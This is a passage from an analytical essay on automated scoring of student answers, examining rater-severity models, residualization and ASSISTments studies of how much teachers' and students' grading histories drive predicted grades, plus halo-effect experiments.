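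The choice of purpose also affects the numbers because it determines what counts as error. If Elena knows the material but writes a careless explanation, the carelessness is error in an estimate of her ability. If the teacher is grading the explanation itself, the carelessness is part of what is being graded, and the only error is in the teacher's reading. The reliability might then be 0.9 instead of 0.6, which would make the estimates 2.12 and 1.98, a gap of 0.14 instead of 0.56. So most of the statistical advantage of using history in this example comes from estimating something other than the quality of the answer.

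The remaining error is still a problem, but it can be reduced without consulting the student's record. A second teacher could read the answer without seeing the name. If the two readings are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the Spearman-Brown formula, which Lewis derives, gives the reliability of their total as 2r/(1 + r), or about 0.95 when r is 0.9. Someone who wants to know what Elena can do now could also ask her another question.

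History is therefore appropriate when a teacher is deciding whom to check on, or when software is choosing the next exercise. It shouldn't be used to mark an answer, to give feedback on what the answer lacks, or to grade an examination in which students compete. Course placement is a harder case because it depends on an estimate of ability, but students also compete for it and may want to appeal. National grades based on past results, which some countries used when they cancelled examinations during the pandemic, raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

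A grade adjusted out of kindness fits neither purpose well. It is a message to the student, and the teacher can explain it in person. A scoring model trained on such grades will reproduce an average of these adjustments in the scores of students the teacher has never met.

Even a school that wants only estimates of ability should keep the unadjusted scores. If it records the estimates for Elena and Sam, 2.48 and 1.92, as their scores, another program might later apply Kelley's formula again with the same prior means. The estimates would become 2.77 and 1.87, and the gap would grow from 0.56 to 0.90 without any new work from either student.

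## The case for modelling the grader and separating that from the answer

If a school keeps both the grade a teacher gave and the adjusted estimate, anyone can see what the adjustment did. Supporters of the third view want scoring models to work the same way. They accept that teachers differ in strictness, so they give each teacher a separate term in the model and decide openly what to do with it. A developer can report the term, for instance by telling Teacher B that B grades similar work lower than other teachers do, or remove it and score every answer as a teacher of average strictness would.

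Modelling the grader can remove a score gap that blinding can't. In the earlier example, a model without the teachers' names still scored answers with Teacher A's favourite phrase 0.36 higher than answers with Teacher B's. Suppose instead that the model is given the teacher's identity during training, and that the phrase is unrelated to the grade within each class. The teacher's term then accounts for the difference between the classes, so the phrase predicts nothing further and gets no weight. The developer can then remove the gap by setting the teacher's term to the same value for everyone. This is correct if Teacher A marks leniently, but not if A has the stronger class, because the gap then reflects a real difference between the classes.

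### The many-facet Rasch model

Measurement researchers have represented graders in this way for decades. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, describe a model with a term for the severity of the judge as well as the difficulty of the task. *Erickson and colleagues* used a relative of it as a baseline for ASSISTments grades. In the notation of *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), slightly simplified, the many-facet Rasch model is

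log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ.

Pₖ is the probability that a student gets grade k on a task from a particular grader, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next grade down. θ is the student's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and λ is the grader's severity. The threshold τₖ allows some steps on the scale to be harder than others.

The ratio on the left is the odds of the higher grade against the lower one. Since the equation gives the logarithm of the odds, one extra unit of severity divides the odds by e, or about 2.72. Suppose a student will get either a 2 or a 3, and one teacher is equally likely to give each, so the odds of a 3 are 1. With a teacher who is one unit stricter, the odds fall to 0.37 and the probability of a 3 falls from 0.50 to 0.37/1.37, or 0.27. If the first teacher's probability of giving a 3 is 0.90 instead, the odds fall from 9 to 3.31 and the probability falls to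 0.77.

How many grade points a student loses to a stricter teacher also depends on the student. On a scale from 0 to 4 with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, a student whose ability exceeds the task's difficulty by one unit gets 2.87 on average from a teacher with a severity of 0 and 2.00 from a teacher with a severity of 1. For a student whose ability exceeds the difficulty by two units, the averages are 3.48 and 2.87. The stricter teacher lowers the first student's average by 0.87 of a point and the second's by only 0.61, because grades bunch together near the top of the scale.

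Leaving the grades unadjusted also involves an assumption about severity. The manual for Facets, Linacre's software for fitting the model, describes raw scores as a "Procrustean solution" because they treat all judges as equally severe (Winsteps' *Subset detection = Yes*).

### Telling a strict teacher from a weak class

The model can estimate severity only if the grades contain some comparison between graders. Teacher A marked 90% of answers correct and Teacher B marked 30%. The log-odds are 2.20 for A and −0.85 for B, a gap of 3.04. If every student has only one teacher, the model can attribute the whole gap to severity, the whole gap to the students' ability, or any mixture of the two. To see why, add a number c to the ability of everyone in B's class and add the same c to B's severity:

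(θ + c) − δ − (λ + c) − τₖ = θ − δ − λ − τₖ.

Every predicted probability is the same whatever the value of c, so more grades from the same two classes cannot determine c. In statistical terms, severity is not identified. Facets will still print estimates, but Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* warns that they are only one of infinitely many solutions, "all equally likely".

Having both teachers grade some of the same answers solves the problem. Suppose A also grades the answers from B's class, without seeing B's grades, and marks 50% correct. A's log-odds for those answers is 0 and B's is −0.85, so B is 0.85 units stricter than A. The remaining 2.20 units are a difference between the classes.

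Grading can be shared without two people reading the same answer. Winsteps' *Subset connection demonstration* describes a plan in which each person writes three essays and a different rater grades each one. Every essay gets only one grade, but each writer connects three raters, and together the writers connect all of them. The plan assumes that a person's ability is the same for all three essays. It also gives less precise estimates than having every rater grade every essay, a trade-off that *Judging Plans and Facets* describes.

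Most classrooms have no such links, because one teacher grades all of a student's work in a subject for the year. Students who change teachers in the autumn would provide a link, but only if the analyst knew how much they had learned or forgotten between the two teachers' grades. The Japan Association for Language Teaching (JALT) published a question about the same problem from the organizer of a one-day speech contest, which had divided 51 students among three rooms, each with its own panel of three judges. The three students with the highest scores won prizes, but no judge had sat in two rooms, so no one could tell from the scores alone whether the winners had spoken better or had more lenient judges.

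An analyst can also supply the link by assumption. Linacre's *Subsets.txt* gives instructions for assuming either that the groups of judges are equally severe on average or that the groups of examinees are equally able. Equal ability is a sensible assumption if examinees were assigned to judges at random, as in the example in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*. But schools seldom assign students to teachers at random, and some group them by past results.

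Uto and Aramaki (2024), in *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, measured how wrong the estimates can be. They used 1,805 English essays by students in grades 7 to 10, graded on a five-point scale by 38 untrained online raters, with about four raters per essay. They took the estimates from all the data as their standard, then divided the students and raters into two non-overlapping groups and analysed each separately.

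In one division, the second group had very strong students and strict raters. The students' average ability was 0.62 by the standard but 0.03 in the separate analysis. The raters were stricter than those in the first group by the standard (−0.24 against −0.51), but looked more lenient in the separate analyses (−0.90 against −0.52). The typical error in a student's estimated ability was 0.65. It fell to 0.45 when the groups shared five students and to 0.36 when they shared ten.

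Uto and Aramaki also tried using the essay text as the link. They trained an essay scorer on the first group, applied it to the second group's essays, and used only the average and spread of its predictions. The error fell to 0.30, lower than with ten shared students. However, the scorer has to be accurate for this method to work well. In another division, the second group was weaker by 0.74, but the scorer's predictions showed a gap of only 0.40. The adjusted estimates would therefore attribute almost half of a real difference in ability to the raters.

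### What grader terms add in practice

A developer who has estimated severity can correct the labels before training. Okano and Uto (2020) tested this in *アノテータのバイアスに頑健な小論文自動採点手法* (roughly, "an automated essay scoring method robust to annotator bias"), using the same essays and 37 raters, with three to five raters grading each essay. They first used all the grades to estimate each rater's severity, consistency and use of the scale. Then they picked one rater's grade at random for each essay, and repeated this to get ten sets of labels.

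A scorer trained on the raw grades gave noticeably different results depending on which raters had been randomly chosen. The weighted kappa between its predictions from different sets of raters averaged 0.678. With adjusted labels, it rose to 0.785, and the typical difference between predictions fell from 0.260 to 0.160 of a point. This is good evidence that the adjustment makes a scorer less dependent on who graded the training essays, but it doesn't show that the scores were more accurate. Unlike most teachers, the raters graded some of the same essays and didn't know the students.

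Some work models the scoring program's errors but not the human grader's. *Joint Item Response Models for Manual and Automatic Scores* (Bengs, Brefeld and colleagues, 2025) adds a term for the program's errors when estimating students' abilities, and tests this on eight reading questions from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. It treats the human score as the gold standard, so any severity in the human grading remains in the ability estimates.

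Zhang, Heffernan and Lan (2023), in *Modeling and Analyzing Scorer Preferences in Short-Answer Math Questions*, used classroom grades from the platform that Erickson and colleagues had studied. Excluding teachers with few grades left 118,079 answers and 203 teachers. They used BERT, a language model, to turn each question and answer into an embedding, and compared three models for predicting the grade. The first treated all teachers alike. The second gave each teacher a preference for or against each grade from 0 to 4, plus a term for consistency. The third, the most flexible, let a teacher's preferences depend on the text of the question and answer.

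Kappa was 0.617 for the model that treated all teachers alike, 0.628 for the model with fixed teacher preferences, and 0.641 for the model with teacher preferences that depended on the text. The corresponding AUCs were 0.768, 0.770 and 0.779. The gains are modest and apply only to teachers whose grades were in the training data.

The preferences are more informative than the gains. Almost half of the teachers were in a group with little preference for any grade. Another group gave mostly 0s and 4s, a pattern that a single severity number can't represent. One teacher gave a 3 to an answer that said only "idk" ("I don't know"). The model with fixed preferences predicted a 0, but the most flexible one predicted a 3, because this teacher tended to give high grades to answers that seemed to have no content. The 3 is the better forecast of the teacher's grade. To score the answer itself, the developer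 should leave out the teacher's part of the prediction, and the score is then 0.

These terms may not measure only preference. More than one teacher scored the same answer in only 523 cases, with a kappa of 0.083 between them, so most of the comparison between teachers relies on similar answers by different students. The teachers who favoured 0s and 4s also graded answers that averaged 14 words and 45% mathematical notation, compared with 22 words and 29% for teachers with little preference. All-or-nothing grading may suit short numerical answers, so part of the apparent preference may come from the tasks.

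Peer grading suits the method better, because several students grade each assignment and each student grades many. *Better Peer Grading Through Bayesian Inference* (Zarkoob, d'Eon and colleagues, 2022) covers four runs of a computer science course. About 120 students each wrote 11 weekly essays, and four or five classmates graded each essay. The basic model treats a peer's grade as the sum of the essay's true grade, the grader's bias and a random error, which is smaller for more reliable graders. It starts with a prior distribution for each unknown and updates them all together as grades come in.

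When Zarkoob and colleagues removed the bias terms, their model became substantially worse at predicting held-out peer grades. They had too few trustworthy staff grades to check whether the corrected grades were closer to the truth, so the result shows that biases are real and predictable, but not how much students gain from correcting them.

Zarkoob and colleagues also report that students found some of the corrected grades confusing and unfair. For example, if four classmates each give an essay a 3 and the model estimates that all four mark half a point too low, the essay's estimated grade is about 3.5, higher than any of them gave. The researchers therefore devised a version in which the final grade is always a rounded weighted average of the peers' grades. This version would have changed 3 to 6% of the grades.

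### Subtracting the teacher's average

A developer without any shared grading can still try residualization, which subtracts from a variable the part that other variables can predict. Borchers and colleagues apply it to ASSISTments data. If the only other variable is the teacher's identity, it takes four steps:

1. Calculate the average of each teacher's grades, which is the best prediction from the teacher's identity alone.
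2. Subtract that average from each of the teacher's grades. What is left is the residual.
3. Do the same for each number in the embeddings, using the average for that teacher's students.
4. Train the model to predict the residual grades from the residual embeddings.

Suppose Teachers C and D each grade three answers, and an independent panel rates the answers in each class 1, 2 and 3. Teacher D gives the same scores as the panel, while Teacher C is lenient and adds a point to each, giving 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting each teacher's average, 3 for C and 2 for D, leaves residuals of −1, 0 and 1 in both classes. This removes C's leniency, so answers of equal quality have equal residuals.

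Now suppose that C, the lenient teacher, has the stronger class:

| Teacher | Panel's rating | Teacher's grade | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The residuals are the same as before, although the classes are different. An answer that the panel rates 2 has a residual of 0 in C's class and 1 in D's. Before the subtraction, the student in C's class was a point ahead for an equally good answer. Afterwards, the student in D's class is a point ahead, so the subtraction has reversed the unfairness without reducing it.

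If the strict teacher has the stronger class instead, both teachers could give 1, 2 and 3. Their averages would then be equal, and the subtraction would not remove C's extra point.

Subtracting a teacher's average therefore removes the quality of the class's work along with the teacher's leniency. The residual shows how an answer compares with the rest of the class, much like grading on a curve. The error can be large. In one of Uto and Aramaki's divisions into two groups, the stronger students had the more lenient raters, but the raters' average severities differed by only 0.11. Analysing the groups separately made that difference look like 0.93, because it puts both groups' average ability close to zero, which has much the same effect as subtracting a teacher's average.

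A developer can avoid some of this damage by using the residuals only to learn a weight for each feature of an answer, then applying those weights to the original features. Suppose one feature matches the panel's rating exactly. Within each class, a one-point rise in the feature goes with a one-point rise in the grade, so its weight is 1. With that weight, the two answers that the panel rated 2 get the same score, and C's class keeps its higher average because its answers are better.

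This fails for features that vary only between classes. If C taught the whole class a clearer way to explain the distributive property and nobody in D's class uses it, the residuals contain no information about what that explanation is worth.

### Whether the remainder is content

Even when a grader's severity is estimated correctly, adjusting for it leaves much of the grader's effect on the grade. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, analysed five years of large-scale essay assessments. They estimated that graders moved the typical score by about 2 points on a 50-point scale, and that 10% of essays would get a score at least 5 points away from their actual quality. Most of this error came from unreliable grading, which subtracting a bias can't remove. In simulated courses, Zarkoob and colleagues similarly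 found that extra weeks of grading improved the estimates of each student's bias but hardly improved the essay grades. Having four people grade each essay instead of one cut the average error from 0.52 to 0.41.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) argues that it may be unrealistic to assume a rater is equally severe with everyone, and that severity may depend on the order in which the rater sees the work. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out that a model with a single severity term for each rater also assumes that every rater can judge the work competently.

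Uto and Aramaki's raters did not fit such a simple model. They used a check on which a good model scores about 0.5 and anything above 0.95 indicates a poor fit. The model with one severity term per rater scored 1.000, while a version with extra terms for each rater's consistency and use of the scale scored 0.563. The poor fit matters because, in the Rasch tradition, the data must fit the model before anyone relies on its comparisons (*Rating the Raters* (2026)).

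In a classroom, the more serious problem is a teacher favouring some students over others. If a teacher gives strong students the benefit of the doubt, the extra points stay in the residuals, because subtracting the teacher's average lowers every student's score by the same amount. A developer could subtract each student's average as well, but that would remove much of the information about what the student knows. Suppose Maya, whose past grades average 3.6, and Daniel, whose past grades average 1.7, hand in the same perfect explanation and both get a 4. Subtracting their averages leaves 0.4 for Maya and 2.3 for Daniel, which measures how far each student exceeded their past average rather than how good the explanation is.

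## How much of a predicted grade comes from history

These adjustments are worth making only if history has a large effect on predicted grades. Two studies of ASSISTments data, published six years apart, measured that effect. Both found that a model can predict grades fairly well without the answer, but their findings about the teacher seem to conflict.

### Predicting grades from the student and the problem

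In 2020, Erickson and colleagues started with 150,447 graded answers and removed the empty ones, including those that had contained only an image. In the remaining data, 891 teachers had graded 141,612 answers by 25,069 students to 2,042 problems.

The baseline was a Rasch model that used only student ability and problem difficulty, so it predicts the same grade for a student on a given problem whatever the student wrote. Its AUC was 0.827, calculated with a version of AUC that handles more than two possible grades.

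The researchers then added the number of words in the answer, followed by the predictions of three models that use the answer's words. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts answers by the words they contain. XGBoost also uses trees, but builds them one after another to correct the remaining errors. An LSTM is a neural network that uses word order. In the results below, the error is the root mean squared error in grade points, and kappa measures exact agreement beyond chance.

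| Inputs | AUC | Error | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student ability and problem difficulty | 0.827 | 0.709 | 0.370 |
| The same, plus number of words | 0.829 | 0.696 | 0.382 |
| The same, plus number of words and XGBoost | 0.832 | 0.679 | 0.390 |
| The same, plus number of words and LSTM | 0.841 | 0.637 | 0.415 |
| The same, plus number of words and random forest | 0.850 | 0.615 | 0.430 |
| Student ability, problem difficulty and teacher strictness | 0.696 | 1.09 | 0.162 |

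The best text model raised the AUC by only 0.023, from a baseline of 0.827. The baseline includes the difficulty of the problem as well as the student's ability, so the 0.827 can't be attributed entirely to history. Erickson and colleagues give no separate figure for student ability. Their test ignored the order of events, so the model could use a student's grades from May to predict one from the previous October.

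It is also unclear how they tested the baseline. Baral and colleagues, who reused the data and the evaluation code, describe cross-validation "at the student level", which normally means all of a student's answers fall in the same tenth of the data. A model trained on the other nine tenths would then have no grades for estimating that student's ability. If the researchers avoided this by fitting the ability terms to all the grades, the baseline's training data included the grades it had to predict.

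The size of the error suggests that something like this may have happened. Botelho and colleagues, who worked with the same data, report that about two thirds of the grades are 4s and 16% are 0s, so predicting the average grade for everyone would give an error of about 1.5 points. An error of 0.709 would mean that the identities of the student and the problem account for nearly 80% of the variance in grades, which is a lot for grades that teachers often change when they regrade the same work. This is an inference from the published figures, but it is a reason to suspect that 0.827 is too high for new answers.

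### Later text models on the same data

Better text models improved grade predictions only slightly. Baral and colleagues built a scorer that copies the grade of the most similar earlier answer. Combined with student ability, problem difficulty and word count, it reached 0.856. They note that this adds little to a baseline that uses no part of the answer.

The gain may be small partly because the text scorers have too few examples. They learn each problem separately, and half of the problems have 47 answers or fewer. But when Erickson and colleagues varied the number of training answers for one problem, their random forest stopped improving at just under 55 answers. For that problem at least, a better model would have helped more than extra answers.

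Botelho and colleagues report an AUC of 0.70 for the copying scorer alone, compared with 0.851 for their version of the combined model. They included the student and problem terms only to compare scoring methods, and warn that using them in practice would probably bias scores "in favour of historically high-performing students".

Kappa, however, puts the models in the opposite order. The text scorer alone reached 0.53, compared with 0.469 for the combined model and 0.370 for the student and problem terms without text. Baral and colleagues think the text scorer's AUC is lower because it outputs a single grade with no indication of how likely the other grades are, which may partly explain the reversal. The combined model ranks answers better, but Botelho and colleagues suspect that it converts its probabilities into grades badly. In these data, then, the text predicts the exact grade better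 than the student and the problem do, even though they better predict how answers rank.

Some grades can't depend on the text of the answer. Botelho and colleagues found 5,704 empty answers in the data, of which 37.5% had received more than a 0 and a few had received a 4. The teachers may have been grading work on paper, so grades that the text can't explain don't necessarily come from history.

More recent scorers use larger language models. *Automated Assessment in Math Education* describes a version of Llama, an openly available model, trained further on ASSISTments answers, and compares it with GPT-4 and the copying scorer. Zhang and colleagues, whose work on teacher preferences was described in the previous section, got an AUC of 0.768 from the question and answer before adding information about the teacher. That is well above 0.70, although the two studies selected their answers differently.

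### From 1.6 million records to 30,585 answers

In 2026, Borchers and colleagues instead left out problem difficulty, used the teacher's past grades in place of the student's ability, and tested their models on later answers.

The researchers began with 1,581,700 records from 10,000 students. Removing records without a valid skill code and answers without any letters left 193,241. They then dropped answers shorter than ten words, which on inspection were mostly guesses, equations or multiple-choice entries, leaving 37,814. Finally, they excluded teachers whose grades never varied, since those grades don't show what a teacher rewards, and removed answers that consisted only of images. This left 30,585 answers from 2,648 students, graded by 99 teachers. Most of the problems were about ratios and proportions in middle school mathematics.

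The ten-word rule removed four fifths of the answers left after the first step. Borchers and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the sample towards students who write more. It may also have made the text look less useful, because answers such as a wrong number or "idk" are among the easiest to grade from the words alone. Excluding teachers whose grades never varied has the opposite effect, since their past grades would have predicted their later ones perfectly, but it removed only 358 answers.

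All the models were linear. The researchers fitted them with the Lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty, λ Σ |wⱼ|, to the mean squared error, where wⱼ is the weight on input j. The penalty shrinks the weights and sets those of inputs that contribute little to exactly zero. A larger λ removes more inputs, and the researchers chose λ by cross-validation.

A linear model is easy to inspect, but it can't check an answer against its question. Given embeddings of both, it scores each separately and adds the two scores, so a phrase adds the same amount to the predicted grade whichever question it answers. Borchers and colleagues acknowledge that more complex models might predict better.

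If full marks were as common in their sample as in the earlier data, they split the grades at a median of 4, and the AUC measures how well a model separates full marks from all lower grades. It does not distinguish a 0 from a 3. This alone means their AUCs are not directly comparable with those from 2020.

### The teacher's average against the answer

The main results on the most recent 20% of answers were as follows.

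| Inputs | Mean squared error | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher prior and answer | 0.0619 | 0.815 (0.804–0.827) |
| Teacher prior | 0.0628 | 0.799 (0.787–0.812) |
| Problem and answer | 0.0772 | 0.632 (0.618–0.648) |
| Answer | 0.0771 | 0.626 (0.611–0.641) |
| Answer, centred | 0.0804 | 0.590 (0.573–0.606) |
| Problem | 0.0789 | 0.560 (0.542–0.576) |

The teacher prior, a single number, predicted the next grade much better than the 384 numbers representing the answer. Later sections discuss whether this is because the model processes the answers poorly or because the answers contain little evidence about the grade.

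Any percentage of the predicted grade attributed to history from these figures would depend on which input is counted first. The answer alone raises the AUC from 0.5 to 0.626, a gain of 0.126, but adding it to a model that already has the teacher prior raises the AUC by only 0.016. The teacher prior adds 0.299 if it comes first and 0.189 if it comes second. The two inputs overlap, perhaps because teachers with high averages assign different problems or have students who write differently.

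Even the gain of 0.016 is somewhat uncertain, because the intervals for the models with and without the answer overlap. Both models were tested on the same data, so a direct test of the difference would be more informative than comparing the intervals, but Borchers and colleagues don't report one.

The differences also look smaller in grade points. The researchers probably rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1, given the size of the mean squared errors. If so, the typical error on the original 0 to 4 scale is about 1.11 points with the answer alone and 1.00 with the teacher prior. Using both lowers the error by less than another 0.01. A model can therefore have a much higher AUC and still be about a point off on a typical answer.

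The AUC of 0.799 probably reflects mostly differences between classes. The teachers in the sample graded an average of about 309 answers each, so one more grade hardly changes a teacher's running average, and the prediction is nearly the same for every student in a class. As in the example of Teachers A and B, a model like this can rank one class above another but can barely rank students within a class. Borchers and colleagues don't report AUCs for individual classes, which would show how much the answer adds when all the students have the same teacher.

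The researchers say they trained models with student priors, but their results table doesn't list any of them. The 2020 baseline includes student ability, but only together with problem difficulty. So neither study shows how well a student's record alone predicts the next grade.

Borchers and colleagues also did not report a test on teachers who were absent from the training data. They write that their adjusted models "generalize better across teachers", but their test set comes from a later period, so it mostly shows whether a pattern lasts over time. A new teacher has no past grades to average, so the models would at first lack their most useful input.

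The teacher prior was an explicit input, so its AUC of 0.799 measures how well the teacher's past marking predicts grades. It doesn't show that a model given only the text would infer the teacher's marking history through a proxy, and the method would not detect a model that did.

The AUC for the answer alone also reflects features other than content. *Predicting Short Response Ratings with Non-Content Related Features* (2024), by Aubrey Condor, found that the number of words and the grammar of a short answer help explain its rating, even in data that several raters had graded meticulously. An embedding can carry such features along with the meaning. It can also reveal which problem the student was answering, which may account for some of the answer's AUC of 0.626, since the text of the problem alone reached 0.560. Centring the embeddings by subtracting an average from each lowered the answer's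 AUC to 0.590.

### From 18 to 40 retained numbers

Borchers and colleagues also tested whether accounting for the teacher makes the content of the answers easier to detect. In the unadjusted model, the Lasso kept 18 of the 384 numbers in the embedding, or 4.7%, and gave the rest a weight of zero. After residualization, which removes what the teacher's identity can predict, it kept 40, or 10.4%. They conclude that the adjustment "sharpened the content signal". They suggest that the teacher prior had been absorbing variation it shares with features of the answer, leaving those features little to add.

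This is plausible, but the count is weak evidence for it. The number of nonzero weights depends on λ, and cross-validation can choose a different λ when the data change. The Lasso also tends to keep one of several similar inputs and drop the others, so a small change in the data can alter which inputs it keeps. A model that keeps more inputs is not necessarily more accurate. The results table has no row labelled as residualized, and the closest comparison, between ordinary and centred embeddings in models with the teacher prior, shows almost no difference, with AUCs of 0.815 and 0.813.

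The retained numbers also have no obvious meaning. Nobody can tell by looking at the 27th number in an embedding whether it measures a student's understanding of ratios, so the researchers had to go back to the answers to learn what the model rewards.

### Where the models disagreed

Of three models, one used only the answer, one used only the teacher prior, and one used both. Each model classified an answer as correct if its predicted grade was above a threshold. The models gave conflicting predictions for more than 1,800 answers, or roughly 30% of the test set.

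In about 1,410 of these cases, the teacher-only and combined models predicted "correct" and the answer-only model did not. The combined model alone predicted "correct" in 126 cases, and the answer-only model alone did so in 110. In another 60, the answer-only and combined models predicted "correct" and the teacher-only model did not. Borchers and colleagues consider these 60 the most useful for a teacher to review, because the content of the answer may have outweighed an unfavourable average.

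The counts exaggerate how often the models would disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers used one threshold for all three models and chose it to produce as much disagreement as possible, which gave them more cases to study. This may also explain why one pattern dominates. A model with weak evidence keeps its predictions close to the average. If the answer-only model's predictions ran from 0.70 to 0.85 and the teacher-only model's from 0.40 to 0.95, then with a threshold of 0.86 the answer-only model would never predict "correct", while the teacher-only model would do so for every lenient teacher. The 1,410 cases could therefore come largely from this difference in spread, without any particular weakness in those answers.

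The counts also compare the models with each other rather than with the teacher's grades. Borchers and colleagues don't say how many of the 60 answers received high grades, so readers can't tell whether the models that used the answer predicted those grades correctly.

Two members of the team read about 300 of the conflicting cases and classified each answer as a conceptual explanation, a procedural explanation or unclassifiable. Half of the sample was typical of its pattern of disagreement and half was extreme, so the examples show what can happen but not how often it happens.

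One student wrote "1 to 4 to 7 to 10" about a sequence, without explanation. The readers judged this insufficient, but the teacher and the history-based model treated it as correct. The researchers call the sequence geometric, but its terms rise by 3 each time, which makes it arithmetic. Without the original question, it is hard to tell whether the student or the description is wrong.

Another answer, "I don't know I just kinda did it", is an example of the off-task remarks that sometimes received credit. Borchers and colleagues say this happened when "student priors were strong". But the history-based model in this comparison had only the teacher's average, so it could not have responded to the student's record. It would have predicted a high grade for any student of a generous teacher. The student's record may have influenced the grade the teacher gave, but that would need separate evidence.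 Both answers as printed are shorter than the ten-word minimum, so they may be excerpts.

The third example shows a mistake by the combined model. A student explaining the rules of exponents wrote that 6² × 6⁰ "would be 3600". The correct value is 36, since 6⁰ is 1. The teacher gave partial credit, and the model's prediction agreed with the teacher's grade. Such agreement is usually counted as a success, although here the model gave credit for incorrect mathematics.

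### Why the teacher term helped in one study and hurt in the other

In the 2026 study, the teacher prior was the best single input. In the 2020 study by Erickson and colleagues, however, adding a term for teacher strictness lowered the AUC from 0.827 to 0.696 and raised the error from 0.709 to 1.09. They added the term because a pilot with 14 teachers had shown large differences in grading. They suggest that the model may have been unable to learn three sets of terms from the data, or that differences between teachers may matter less than the pilot indicated.

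The second explanation can't account for the drop by itself. If teachers hardly differed, their strictness terms would all be close to zero, and the AUC would stay near 0.827. A fall of 0.131 suggests a problem in the fitting.

The cause may be that most students have only one teacher, which makes it impossible to separate a teacher's strictness from the ability of the class, though Erickson and colleagues did not test this. This alone need not make the predictions worse, because every way of dividing the difference between strictness and ability fits equally well. But the researchers fitted the model with variational Bayes, an approximate method, and some versions of it work poorly when two sets of terms can offset each other. If it produced a poor combination of these terms, the predictions would be worse than with no strictness term at all.

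Even with a perfect fit, the strictness term might have added little, because the ability terms already contained some of the same information. Suppose two students would both average 3 with a typical teacher, but one has a strict teacher and averages 2.5, while the other has a lenient teacher and averages 3.5. A model without a strictness term gives the second student a higher ability estimate, and so correctly predicts higher grades for that student as long as the teacher stays the same. The student ability estimates in the 2020 baseline therefore probably include some teacher strictness.

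Borchers and colleagues had the reverse problem because their published models contain no term for the student. A high teacher prior may therefore mean a lenient teacher or an able class. The two studies are compatible on this reading, since a teacher's average is very informative when the model has no other information about the class, and much less so when it already has an estimate for each student.

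Other ASSISTments results suggest that information about the teacher improves predictions less once a model has other information. Zhang and colleagues raised their AUC by at most 0.011 when they modelled teacher preferences, compared with a rise of 0.189 in the 2026 study. Their starting model could combine the question text with the answer, so it may already have picked up differences between teachers who assign different problems. It was also better at interpreting text than a linear model, which left less for the teacher terms to explain.

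Baral and colleagues also used 30,371 answers from 12 teachers who had tried out the scoring tool to examine whether the size of the model's errors depended more on the student, the problem or the teacher. The variance was 0.313 for problems, 0.048 for teachers and 0.034 for students, and they were surprised that teachers mattered so little. However, the table also lists a standard deviation of 0.851 for teachers, which implies a variance of 0.724. One of the two figures must be wrong, and if the listed variance is wrong, teachers mattered most. The teachers had also seen the model's suggested scores while grading, which may have made their grades more alike.

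All of these results come from one platform, and mostly from middle school mathematics. Researchers could settle the disagreement about teachers with data that ASSISTments already has. They would need to fit models with the student's record, the teacher's record, both, and neither, each with and without the answer, and test them all on the same later grades. They would also need to report the AUC within each class, so that using a teacher's average to tell classes apart doesn't raise it.

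## Whether teachers' grades already contain the student's history

A scoring model that gives two students different grades for the same answer may have learned that bias from teachers' grades, or it may have a bias the teachers didn't have. The model's accuracy doesn't show which is true. Students with good records tend to write better answers, so their records would predict their grades even if teachers graded without seeing names. A better test is to have teachers grade the same work while varying what they are told about the student.

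### Experiments on the halo effect

In a classic demonstration of the halo effect, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed people one of two staged interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke with a European accent. People who saw him act warmly rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as appealing, while those who saw him act coldly rated them as irritating.

Malouff, Emmerton and Schutte (2013), in *The Risk of a Halo Bias as a Reason to Keep Students*, randomly assigned psychology lecturers and teaching assistants to grade either a good or a poor oral presentation by the same student. Everyone then graded an unrelated piece of the student's writing, and those who had seen the good presentation gave the writing significantly higher marks.

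A follow-up experiment the next year used 159 graders from more than 60 disciplines and added a group that saw no presentation. Graders who saw the good presentation gave the writing 3.4 points more out of 100 than those who saw the poor one. The third group's average fell in between and did not differ significantly from either, so it is unclear whether the good presentation raised the marks or the poor one lowered them. The statistical evidence was also fairly weak, since the 3.4-point gap was significant only after the researchers moved three extreme marks closer to the rest. The student was also better dressed and groomed in the good video, so the graders may have been responding to appearance as well as performance.

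The gap of 3.4 points was 0.36 standard deviations, so marks for this one piece of writing had a standard deviation of about 9 points. The choice of grader therefore affected the mark much more than the presentation did.

Malouff and Thorsteinsson (2016), in *Bias in grading*, combined 23 analyses from 20 experiments with 1,935 graders and also found an average effect of 0.36 standard deviations. If marks follow a normal distribution, the average mark in the favoured group is higher than about 64% of the marks in the other group. Only some of the experiments concerned past performance. Others gave graders information about a student's ethnicity, attractiveness or educational difficulties, so 0.36 is not an estimate of how a student's record affects grades.

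A halo can also arise when the grader doesn't know the student. One analysis examined undergraduate projects that two people had graded independently. Each grader's marks for different aspects of a project were more alike than they should have been. Supervisors who had met the student regularly showed no more of this halo than the other graders. The halo was strongest among marks for the same section, which suggests that much of it came from reading the work.

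In the most direct experiment on academic records, *Stuck in Place?* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2019), 832 junior high school teachers in rural China each graded a practice essay and then three more that were supposedly by one student at their own school. *Accuracy and Updating* (Loyalka, Chu and colleagues, 2016), the team's analysis plan, describes the design. The first of the three essays came with either no note or a note placing the student in the top or bottom quarter of the school on an earlier test. The researchers also varied whether that essay was good or bad, but gave every teacher the same last two essays.

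The student's reputation changed the grades, and teachers relied more on a bad reputation than on a good one. Kelley's formula would not justify this difference, because it pulls a score towards the prior mean equally strongly whether that mean is high or low. A student labelled as weak could escape the label by writing a good essay straight away, but a single poor essay made the label stick. If grades like these were used to train a scoring model, the training data would already contain the student's history.

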